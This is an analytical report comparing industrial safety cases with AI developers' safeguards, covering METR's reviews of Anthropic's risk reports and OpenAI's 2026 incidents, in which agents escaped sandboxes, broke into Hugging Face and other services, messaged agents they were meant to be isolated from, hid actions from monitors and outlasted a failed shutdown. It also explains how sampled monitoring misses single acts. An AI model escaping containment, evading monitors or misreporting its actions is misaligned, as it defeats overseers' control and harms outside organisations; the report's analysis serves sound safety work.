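The same review reports a remaining weakness in Anthropic's monitoring, which covered only 10 per cent of the use of Claude Code, its programming agent. METR recommended bringing this closer to 100 per cent. If the 10 per cent is a random sample of sessions and the monitor detects all misbehaviour in them, a model that misbehaves in a single session has a 90 per cent chance of going undetected. If it misbehaves in 44 sessions, the chance that none is detected falls to about 1 per cent (0.9⁴⁴). Monitoring a tenth of sessions is therefore a reasonable way to discover repeated misbehaviour, but it would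 probably miss a single serious act. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR describes a test in which one of its researchers got past some of Anthropic's monitoring, but judges that current models would find this very hard.

METR's recommendation to widen the monitoring has no owner or deadline. An outside reviewer can describe a weakness, the route it opens and the evidence for it, but only the company can decide who will deal with it, by when, and who accepts the risk in the meantime.

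### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also covered the danger that a model could take over scientific research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not come close to fully automating AI research, and concluded that the overall risk was very low.

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the tests Anthropic used for this purpose, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five at first gave answers implying it might, including two who said it was already possible. After contacting those five, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

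METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with this evidence. One is that the lowest likelihood respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people would have given this answer whether they each put the chance at 40 per cent or at one in a thousand, but only the lower estimate would support a claim that the risk is very low.

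The survey may also have steered people towards that answer. Anthropic told staff in the title and opening lines that it would use the survey to decide whether to rule out a higher risk level, and in the key table it asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so anyone who had been too optimistic had no similar chance to reconsider. METR saw only summaries of those conversations and found no reason in them to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

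Fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent, four of them after a follow-up, and one never answered the question directly. The missing answer changes the total very little, but "none of the participants" sounds much firmer than the responses were.

METR also found a route that the argument left out, in which an AI system could do all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction of the research. This would not be full automation, but it could still make AI progress much faster, and even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would not have ruled it out.

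METR (2026) stated in May that it "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low if it relied only on the evidence in the original report. It did agree, because of its own tests on Opus 4.6 and because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

This is better evidence than the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, because it concerns what the model can do. If Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job, some of its many users would probably have noticed. But most of this evidence arrived after the release, so it could not have justified the decision to release. It is also no use for a model that a company keeps for its own staff. METR points out that the argument does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, so Anthropic would need new evidence for that model.

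### What changed after the reviews

Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with METR's review and with a second review by an internal Anthropic team. They substantially revised their account of how sabotage could happen. They also say the work supported changes to training that were meant to make the model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

An earlier draft of that METR review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. For the March 2026 review, METR removed two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic's revisions, and another that private correspondence had already settled. In May, METR removed one significant and one minor issue because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey result. It kept its objections to the survey's design and to the missing route, since answering those would take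 new evidence or a new argument.

These counts are a poor measure of progress because some issues in the final October review were new, and an issue can disappear because the company has added a sentence. METR (2026) dealt with this by publishing reviews of both the original and revised text, and asks readers to use the review of the original. That review shows how good the report was before an outsider helped to improve it, which is a better guide to reports that no outsider reads.

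METR then extended this kind of work to other companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August 2026, covers events up to 15 July. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, had the power to request an outside review of that report but had not used it. Zvi thinks it should do so next time. Each of the three METR reviews led to corrections, so a report without such a review probably needs some too.

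### What publication can give away

Publishing H73 would not have made a fuel leak more likely, because describing a physical hazard does not change it. The main arguments for secrecy in such cases are therefore commercial or military. BAE Systems also withheld the number of open hazards from its own customer, although neither argument applies there.

If a report describes how to get past an AI assistant's classifiers, people who want to misuse the assistant can copy the method. A future model might also learn from published reports how its developer monitors it. A developer that published every remaining vulnerability in full could therefore weaken its own barriers.

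Withholding details can also hide flaws in the argument. METR learned how the survey worked from questions that Anthropic sent it privately. Someone who read only the sentence about "none of the participants" could not have known that "unlikely" covered everything up to 50 per cent. Nothing about the survey would have helped an attacker, and publishing the questions would have let any careful reader find the problem.

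An attacker usually needs to know how to exploit a weakness, while a reader judging the risk needs to know how serious it is and what the developer is doing about it. A developer can therefore write the same entry at two levels of detail. In this invented example, a classifier misses requests that users disguise in a particular way.

| Part of the entry | Published version | Version for an outside reviewer |
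|---|---|---|
| Weakness | One classifier misses some disguised requests | The disguise, with working examples |
| Route | A novice could get forbidden answers about weapons | Which answers, and in what order a novice would need them |
| Evidence | A red team took six hours to find the weakness | Full records of the red team's attempts |
| Likely harm | The estimated increase in successful attempts per year | The calculation and its inputs |
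| Interim measure | A second check now covers these requests | How the check works and what it still misses |
| Owner, deadline and acceptance | Job titles and dates | The people's names |

Once the developer has fixed the weakness and confirmed that the fix works, it can publish more. Until then, readers can still tell from the public version that a deadline has passed.

### Judging what a company blacks out

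METR assessed Anthropic's redactions, the passages the company removed before publication, on four criteria: how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the removals fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements.

The last test protects readers the most. They cannot judge whether a hidden passage contains a weak argument, but someone who has read the passage can tell them whether it affects the conclusion. For its report on the four companies, METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

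The public version of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions. Anthropic said four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the safety redaction also protected the company's own security. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic somewhat and tell the public little about the risk, though the company could have released part of one with little harm.

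In 2025 Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this. This assures readers that the company has not quietly altered the rest. METR also asked for a summary of one redacted subject, which was how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Readers of the final report learn that Anthropic gave METR an estimate.

A company can also leave out evidence without redacting anything. The section on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to assess, yet it relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude that material. Readers are less likely to notice this kind of omission than a redaction, because a summary of unpublished evidence looks complete.

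### Showing the evidence to reviewers

The usual compromise is controlled disclosure, in which the developer shows confidential evidence to a few outsiders, who publish their conclusions without the details. The October 2025 review, which took about ten weeks, is one example.

Anthropic first gave a small group at METR the unredacted draft, and later its internal team's review and samples of test data. METR and Anthropic staff discussed them in a shared online channel. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on, including that the model had never been seen deliberately underperforming in tests and that training had not penalised it for writing down deceptive thoughts. METR asked Anthropic to let employees see the company's answers, so that someone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

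METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but it spoke to only one before publishing. It found no substantial inconsistencies, though one volunteer is weak evidence that a company's statements are accurate. METR could not directly verify the computing estimate or publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. On such points the public has to trust METR, which has to trust Anthropic.

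The arrangement produced results that publication alone probably would not have. The checklist led to the correction about training pressure, and private correspondence revealed the missing survey answer. In another exchange, METR learned that one of Anthropic's experiments on hidden sabotage had methodological problems. These problems probably made Opus 4.6 look better at sabotage than it was, which was mildly reassuring about the model, but the discovery also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

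The developer may also have some control over what the reviewers publish. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic checked all three reviews before publication. It made no changes to the 2025 review. In March 2026 METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and the May review had no redactions.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews. It let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so after a veto people would at least have asked what had happened to it. METR wants companies in future to be able to remove only sensitive details. That would be an improvement, because a company is most tempted to veto an unfavourable review, and if it did, the published reviews would make its reports look better than they were.

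## How further barriers are chosen

When a calculation shows that a tank is over its limit, the right remedy depends on which part of the argument for sufficiency has failed. The remedy may be an extra barrier, a repair, a test or an empty tank. An extra barrier in the wrong place can leave the risk almost unchanged.

| Shortfall | Remedy | At the tank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier acts on a route | Put a barrier on that route, or close the route | Stop petrol before it reaches the rim, since the wall cannot hold vapour | Monitor a kind of work that nobody was monitoring |
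| A barrier fails too often | Repair or replace it | Replace the level sensor | Fix an automatic shutdown that did not stop a model |
| Several barriers can fail through one cause | Add a barrier without that weakness, or remove what they share | Install a shut-off with its own sensor | Stop separate environments from relying on one shared service |
| Nobody knows how well a barrier works | Gather better evidence | Test the float as well as the circuit | Have outsiders try to evade the monitors |
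| The risk is over the limit in the meantime | Restrict use, pause or do not proceed | Keep the tank half full, or empty it | Take away the model's tools, pause its training or withhold it |

Each remedy addresses only certain problems. A second classifier doesn't stop a thief from copying the model, and six more months of testing won't seal a leaking joint. When the doubt is whether an existing device works, testing it can be cheaper than adding a new one. For example, if the float in a shut-off might stick, someone can lift it to check.

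Some uncertainties are harder to resolve than to protect against, such as how high a tsunami could be at Fukushima Daiichi. When a barrier is cheap and the missing evidence would take years to gather, it makes sense to install the barrier first.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers also rank possible measures by how much each relies on something working at the moment of danger. This ranking, the hierarchy of controls, usually has five levels, and engineers consider them from the top:

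1. Elimination removes the hazard. The company stops storing petrol at the depot.
2. Substitution replaces the hazard with a smaller one. The tank holds diesel, which gives off far less vapour.
3. Engineering controls are equipment that keeps the hazard away from people, such as the shut-off and the wall.
4. Administrative controls are rules and working practices, such as a lower maximum level or a second operator during deliveries.
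5. Personal protective equipment, such as flame-resistant clothing, protects people whom the hazard reaches.

An empty tank cannot overfill, so no equipment or person has to act to prevent a spill. A barrier that relies on an operator requires the operator to respond every time. Protective clothing protects only the person wearing it and does not prevent a stream from being polluted.

The hierarchy gives an order in which to look for measures, but it doesn't show how effective each one is. A well-trained operator may be a better barrier than a poorly maintained valve. Eliminating a hazard in one place can also move it somewhere else. If the company closes the tank and transports the petrol by lorry instead, some of the risk moves to the roads.

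For an AI model, elimination could mean not training it, or leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Giving a routine job to a weaker model is substitution. Automatic shutdowns and sandboxes (closed computing environments for running a model) are engineering controls. Approvals and on-call staff are administrative controls. The closest equivalent to protective clothing is the security of outside organisations that a model might attack. The approach Feakins and colleagues recommend follows much the same order.

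Restricting use, pausing and not proceeding belong in this hierarchy too. Filling the tank only halfway gives the operator more time to respond. Keeping it empty until a repair is finished eliminates the hazard temporarily, and closing it does so permanently.

Suppose the alarm and the shut-off share a sensor, so that petrol escapes through overfilling about 35 times in 100,000 years, and a repair will take three months. If the tank stays in use, the chance of an escape during the repair is about 9 in 100,000. A limit of one escape in 100,000 years would allow that much risk over nearly nine years. Emptying the tank avoids the risk while it is out of use, but if nothing is repaired in that time, the risk returns when the tank is refilled.

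### The last repairs to the tank

The next table compares ways of dealing with overfilling, given the same limit of one escape in 100,000 years.

| What the depot does | Escapes through overfilling in 100,000 years | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the alarm and the shut-off on one sensor | 35 | No |
| Adds a second shut-off on the same sensor | About 30 | No |
| Gives the existing shut-off its own sensor | 10 | No |
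| Adds a shut-off with its own sensor that fails one time in ten | About 3.5 | No |
| Adds a shut-off with its own sensor that fails one time in a hundred | About 0.35 | Yes |
| Gives the existing shut-off its own sensor and adds another, also with its own, that fails one time in ten | 1 | Only just |

The second shut-off in the table could be the same kind of valve as the one that lowers the figure to 3.5, with only the sensor that closes it being different. Rewiring the existing shut-off to a different sensor lowers the figure more than adding a new shut-off to the shared sensor.

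The figure of 0.35 is reliable only if there is good evidence that the new device fails one time in a hundred. A failure rate of one in 35 would be enough to meet the limit, but by the rule of three, supporting even that rate takes about 105 tests without a failure. With monthly tests, that would take almost nine years, so the depot would want records from identical devices elsewhere. The last option in the table doesn't need an unusually reliable device, but it leaves no margin for error.

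The depot could also reach 0.35 by rebuilding the wall so that it leaks one time in 1,000 instead of one in ten. For overfilling, the better wall and the better shut-off are equally good. For other routes they are very different:

- The shut-off acts before petrol reaches the rim, so it cuts spills, and the vapour clouds they produce, from 350 in 100,000 years to 3.5. The wall would leave them at 350.
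- The wall would cut escapes through the rusting floor from 200 in 100,000 years to 2. The shut-off would leave them at 200.

So the depot can install the better shut-off and still have a tank far over its limit. Suppose it then inspects the floor regularly and fits new plates wherever the steel is thin, which cuts floor leaks from one in 50 years to one in 1,000. It also adds a second floor under the first, which lets only one leak in 20 through, and the existing wall holds nine in ten of those. Petrol would then escape 0.5 times in 100,000 years because of floor leaks and 0.35 times because of overfilling, or 0.85 times in all.

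The tank is now within its limit, provided that the same cause doesn't rust both floors and that there is no third route. The limit covers only liquid petrol beyond the wall. The depot has never set a limit for vapour clouds, and until it does, nobody can say whether 3.5 spills in 100,000 years are few enough or whether the tank also needs a gas detector.

### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI had to choose its remedies with much less information. That July, it was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the models as agents inside a sandbox. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They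 were trying to solve the test, and Hugging Face's database held solutions.

Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, calls the breach of Hugging Face serious but its immediate consequences limited. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, the agents first tried to get out as early as 9 July, and the breach lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's staff found the traces in their own logs on the weekend of 18–19 July.

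The sandbox failed, which was a shortfall in performance. The evaluations also ran on a system that OpenAI did not monitor by default, so there was no barrier on that route to detect the failure. Other safeguards were off as well, which left the sandbox as almost the only barrier.

Agents in separate tests could also reach the same internal service, which weakened the isolation of all of them. The technical report describes how agents used this service to exchange messages in May and damaged it badly enough to cause an outage in early July. Both events were reasons to doubt that the sandboxes kept agents apart. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

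OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses an earlier cause, which was that the agents had difficult tasks and no safe way to give up. If agents could report being stuck during a test without penalty, they might make fewer attempts to escape. This remedy would rank near the top of the hierarchy, though its success depends on how the model behaves.

### What OpenAI added in August

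OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a narrower way of running code, then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could restart.

OpenAI also paused some training. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tried out its safeguards on smaller runs.

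OpenAI's 18 August account describes changes that fit the shortfalls fairly well. The company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and required stronger sandboxes for model-written code. It designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet.

To close the gap in coverage, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look at the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within the next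 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

That last rule is sensible because it settles in advance what happens when nobody is sure. In theory, it also meant that a model could keep running for at most about an hour after the system detected something serious.

### The September escape

On 20 September the new arrangements faced a real demand, and a containment barrier failed again. A research model in training found a gap in the restrictions on network access and reached the live internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links OpenAI's second pause to this event.

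The monitors worked better, flagging the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. But the automatic shutdown failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert.

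Detection therefore took at most 15 of roughly 165 minutes. Doubling the monitors' speed would have saved about seven minutes, while a working shutdown could have saved more than two hours. A developer would have reduced the delay more by fixing the shutdown than by buying better monitors.

### What the July replay can show

OpenAI later tested its expanded monitors on a recording of the July incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, as Business Today reported, and more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene. This result and the September escape are evidence about different things.

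| Question | Live escape in September | Replay of July |
|---|---|---|
| Did the monitors notice? | Yes, within 15 minutes | Yes, after about 30 minutes |
| Had their designers already studied this event? | No | Yes |
| Did staff react? | Someone began a review three minutes after the alert | The replay did not test this |
| Did the model stop? | Only after another two and a half hours | The replay did not test this |
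| Could the agents have changed their behaviour? | Yes | No, because the recording was fixed |

OpenAI built these monitors after studying the July incident, so detecting it was close to the minimum requirement. Detecting it is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a new kind of escape, although a failure would have been alarming. The agents in a recording also can't notice the monitors and try to avoid them.

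OpenAI's claim about having enough time is still plausible. Even with a delay as long as September's, staff would have stopped the July agents more than a day before they reached Hugging Face. This assumes that someone eventually managed to stop them and that the agents did nothing different in the meantime.

The September escape is better evidence of detection because nobody had arranged it, but it is only one success, and a monitor that catches half of all escapes would have had an even chance of catching it. OpenAI also can't count the escapes its monitors have missed. By late October, its review of past activity had led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

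The blogger thezvi wants developers to treat an attempted escape as an incident even when a barrier stops it. Developers need to record the stopped attempts as well as the successful ones because they estimate a barrier's probability of failure on demand by dividing the number of successful escapes by the total number of attempts.

### The second pause

The second pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. Before that, it had set teams of AI agents to break out of the research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These weaknesses let them leave sandboxes, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate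 with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

OpenAI fixed what the agents had found. It also reported that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to use, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. If agents used an easy route, the company's protection would depend on stopping the model quickly, which it had failed to do in September.

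Outsiders had also found weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they discovered a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

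OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this as building an offline world. Because it relies on sandboxes and network perimeters to keep the models offline, it is better classed as an engineering control, which can fail, than as elimination. The September environment was also meant to be isolated. In July, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos had said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that such tests belong in an environment completely air-gapped from the internet, meaning one with no connection to it. A real air gap would be closer to elimination, as long as nobody later connects something for convenience.

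### Safety cases that can stop a training run

On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines start with technical barriers. According to The Indian Express, these include checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, attacking every service that a model could access during training, and storing records of agents' activity where no one can alter them. Monitors should also be able to pause a run automatically.

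Under the guidelines, staff also record their dissent and imagine in advance how the run might go wrong. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist must each approve the run. Thezvi considers these approvals veto points, and would add the board and members of the technical staff.

A veto makes "do not proceed" one of the ordinary options, because someone can refuse without first devising a better barrier. But three executives' vetoes are not independent barriers, because if all three read the same summary and it omits an open hazard, they are likely to make the same mistake. QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case added no protection, because QinetiQ had not read the reports.

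The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model's use inside the company and its release need a separate argument. And thezvi suspects that carrying out every item would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. One of his worries is the habit of listing things, and a list alone cannot show that the safeguards are sufficient.

Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November, addresses the failure to stop a run. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

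1. A researcher's job asks Control Room for an identifying number. A job in which models act as agents must also be linked to an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the system that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
3. If a monitor or a member of staff decides to stop the job, Control Room withdraws permission, and the model produces nothing further after at most 35 seconds.

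OpenAI put this check in the systems that run its models because researchers' own programs vary too much and change too often to hold a critical safety function. Control Room also "fails closed", so if it breaks down, no research job gets any output. At Buncefield, by contrast, the petrol kept flowing when the gauge stuck.

The 35 seconds start only after someone or something decides to stop the job. If Control Room had been in place in September and staff had taken their full 30 minutes to consider the alert, the model would have stopped about 49 minutes after the breach instead of 165. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the surrounding research program may keep running after the model has stopped, so a command the model has already issued might still take effect. OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures for false alarms.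 The false-alarm figures matter because researchers who lose a week's work to a false alarm will want exceptions.

### The combined protections in November

In its 18 November account, OpenAI describes four layers of protection and says it changes how much it relies on each as a model moves towards release. During training, OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, so it depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once staff use the model for practical work, a sealed environment would make it useless. According to ITHome, models at this stage can reach more of the internet, as well as the company's messages and code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the software around it.

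This is a reasonable way to match barriers to routes, but the barrier that OpenAI trusts least during training becomes one of the most important afterwards. Evidence of alignment therefore has to improve when the sandbox opens. A good record inside the sandbox won't be enough, because the model had fewer opportunities to do harm there.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of such evidence: fixed tests for known kinds of misbehaviour, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. None of them can cover every situation a model will meet. In one study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although OpenAI had expected models to behave better when they suspected a test. This is a good sign for those models, but it also means the tests measured something slightly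 different from what their designers supposed.

OpenAI also brought in outsiders to examine some of the remaining doubts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that the monitors would detect a model's reasoning about how to subvert its safeguards. This remedy provides evidence rather than a new barrier, but if Apollo refutes the claim about the monitors, OpenAI will know that it needs another barrier.

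### Cost, complexity and false confidence

OpenAI's monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that this will reduce profits, make it harder for new companies to build frontier models and delay new products. These drawbacks are real, but they would be hard to call grossly disproportionate under the British test, because a fifth more computing seems modest compared with an incident like July's in a hospital or a power grid. The comparison would be easier to make if OpenAI published how many serious incidents the monitors catch.

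Complexity is a harder objection to dismiss, because a component that supports isolation can also become a way out. The agents escaped in July through a service that let them download approved software, presumably without needing the open internet. Monitors bring similar problems, since they need access to sensitive records and someone has to maintain them.

A remedy can also make a system simpler. OpenAI removed shared services and cut back standing privileges, and Control Room replaces many separate ways of stopping a job with a single check. But centralising the check creates a new shared cause of failure. Making the check fail closed protects against a breakdown, but not against a fault that makes it approve everything.

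False confidence also played a part in the July incident. According to The Decoder, the models ran without their usual safeguards because OpenAI assumed the sandbox would hold. Adding a barrier can increase risk if it leads people to remove another. Suppose a monitor misses one escape attempt in 20, and a developer adds a sandbox that fails one time in ten. With both in place and failing independently, one attempt in 200 succeeds. If staff trust the sandbox and switch off the monitor, one in ten succeeds, twice as many as with the monitor alone. A developer can guard against this by requiring the same analysis for removing a barrier, even for a single test, as for adding one.

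### Whether any available set would be enough

An anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do", as The Decoder reported. People at the company had always tried to fix the sandboxes after earlier escapes, but the models had found other ways out. If that pattern continues, each new model will need new barriers.

The employee is surely right about patches, but defence in depth doesn't require them to be perfect. In September the containment failed but the monitors detected it, and a working shutdown would have limited the model's time outside to less than an hour. OpenAI also continuously attacks its research environments with its strongest models, so it can find some weaknesses before a model in training does. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, which would let the defences improve along with the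 capabilities they have to contain.

This reply depends on the defenders keeping up. A test by today's strongest model is poor evidence about a stronger one, and a model that checks the containment of its own successor may share its weaknesses or conceal what it finds. GPT-6.2 Astra came with OpenAI's strongest safeguards so far, yet in some tests it was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi thinks these safeguards are worth something but would probably not be enough when it mattered most. He accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

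Nobody has the evidence to settle this disagreement for models that don't exist yet, but it affects the choice of remedy. If no available set of barriers would bring the next model within the limit, adding some of them anyway is a mistake, and the remaining options are to restrict the model, wait or not build it.

OpenAI has used the last of these in a limited form. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond its instructions without asking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the decision was a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The company hoped to train later models from the same base. The case shows that OpenAI will withhold a product that behaves badly, but it is weaker evidence that the company would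 abandon a very useful one because its barriers were insufficient.

The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks OpenAI wrongly starts by assuming that training must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. He would expect a company to train only if it can first guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems, and he considers any difficulty in giving that guarantee the laboratory's problem. For thezvi, whether a guarantee must come first depends on the size of the possible harm. A developer could reasonably accept some damage if it could easily afford to pay for it and did pay. No developer could compensate for a catastrophe, so by that reasoning a developer whose training run could cause one must prove beforehand that its barriers are sufficient.

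## Who decides that the barriers are sufficient

If a developer must prove beforehand that its barriers are sufficient, somebody has to judge the proof. Four roles are involved:

- The author writes the safety case.
- The reviewer looks for mistakes in it and reports them.
- The risk owner accepts the risk, decides to go ahead and answers for the consequences.
- The authority can forbid the activity, even if everyone else is satisfied.

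At the depot, engineers write the safety case, an outside consultant reviews it, the director accepts the risk, and a government regulator can close the tank. The consultant has to be free to report bad news, and the director has to be able to refuse to accept the risk. The regulator needs legal powers and staff who can understand the safety case.

Scrutiny is weaker when one person holds more than one role. A director who wrote the safety case will probably find it convincing, and a consultant who recommended the shut-off has a reason not to criticise it.

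### British nuclear licensing

Britain separates the four roles when it licenses nuclear sites. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a company needs a licence to run a reactor, and the regulator, ONR, attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence.

The company is responsible for the safety case. It may pay contractors to write parts, but its own staff must understand those parts well enough to judge them. Staff who did not write the case assess it, and a nuclear safety committee advises on the most important proposals. If the company plans to reject the committee's advice, it has to tell ONR and explain why. Managers then decide whether to go ahead, and at certain points they also need ONR's permission.

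ONR's inspectors closely examine the parts that matter most rather than reworking every calculation. The company remains responsible for the plant after ONR gives permission, and ONR can still order a shutdown.

The company has to show that the reactor is safe enough, rather than ONR having to show that it is dangerous. In March 2018 EDF Energy shut down Reactor 3 at Hunterston B in Scotland to inspect its graphite core, and found cracks forming faster than its models had predicted. The existing safety case allowed only a limited number of cracks. The reactor stayed off until August 2020, when ONR accepted a new case and permitted about six more months of operation.

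The burden of proof can settle a case when the evidence is poor. Suppose the depot's limit is one escape in 5,000 years, and the evidence shows only that the true rate is somewhere between one in 3,000 and one in 10,000. The depot can't use the tank if it has to prove that the tank is within the limit, but it can if the regulator has to prove that the tank is over the limit. The depot can gather better evidence more easily than the regulator can, but it has a reason to do so only if it has the burden of proof. But under that rule, a tank that meets the limit may stand empty for years.

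### What the rules for AI require

The table compares several arrangements for frontier AI. The two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, appear as their sponsors proposed them in 2025.

| Arrangement | Must the developer describe its barriers? | Must it argue that they are sufficient? | Can an outsider judge the argument and stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly; it must assess and reduce large-scale risks | Yes, but the developer needs no permission before release |
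| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, against its own criteria | The EU's AI Office receives the argument, and the powers come from the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | It publishes its method and a summary of its risk assessments | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Much as in California | No, but the state can seek fines |
| SB 813 | Only if it wants a certificate | Only if it wants a certificate | A private body could refuse the certificate but not stop the model |
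| AB 1405 | No | No | No; it concerns the conduct of auditors |
| White House accord | It pledges internal controls | No | It pledges to use outside auditors or evaluators, who cannot stop the model |

The EU comes closest to the nuclear arrangement. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. But the Commission has to find a problem and act on it, whereas ONR can simply withhold permission.

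Companies choose whether to sign the Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter set criteria for acceptable risk and send the AI Office a report explaining why their model meets them. They also commit to outside evaluation, with some exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code calls for evaluators to have appropriate access but leaves unclear what that means in practice.

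Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews whether its protections are adequate, but the company decides what counts as adequate. It could therefore publish a weak standard, meet it and comply with that part of the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works much the same way. The state's legislators first voted to forbid releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version relies on disclosure.

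SB 813 would have let private bodies certify models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them. Such a register makes it easier to trace bad auditors, but it doesn't give auditors any power over a model.

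Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, and nobody can enforce it in court. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### A power to stop a model

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The US had no general AI law at the time, and Congress had still not passed one in October.

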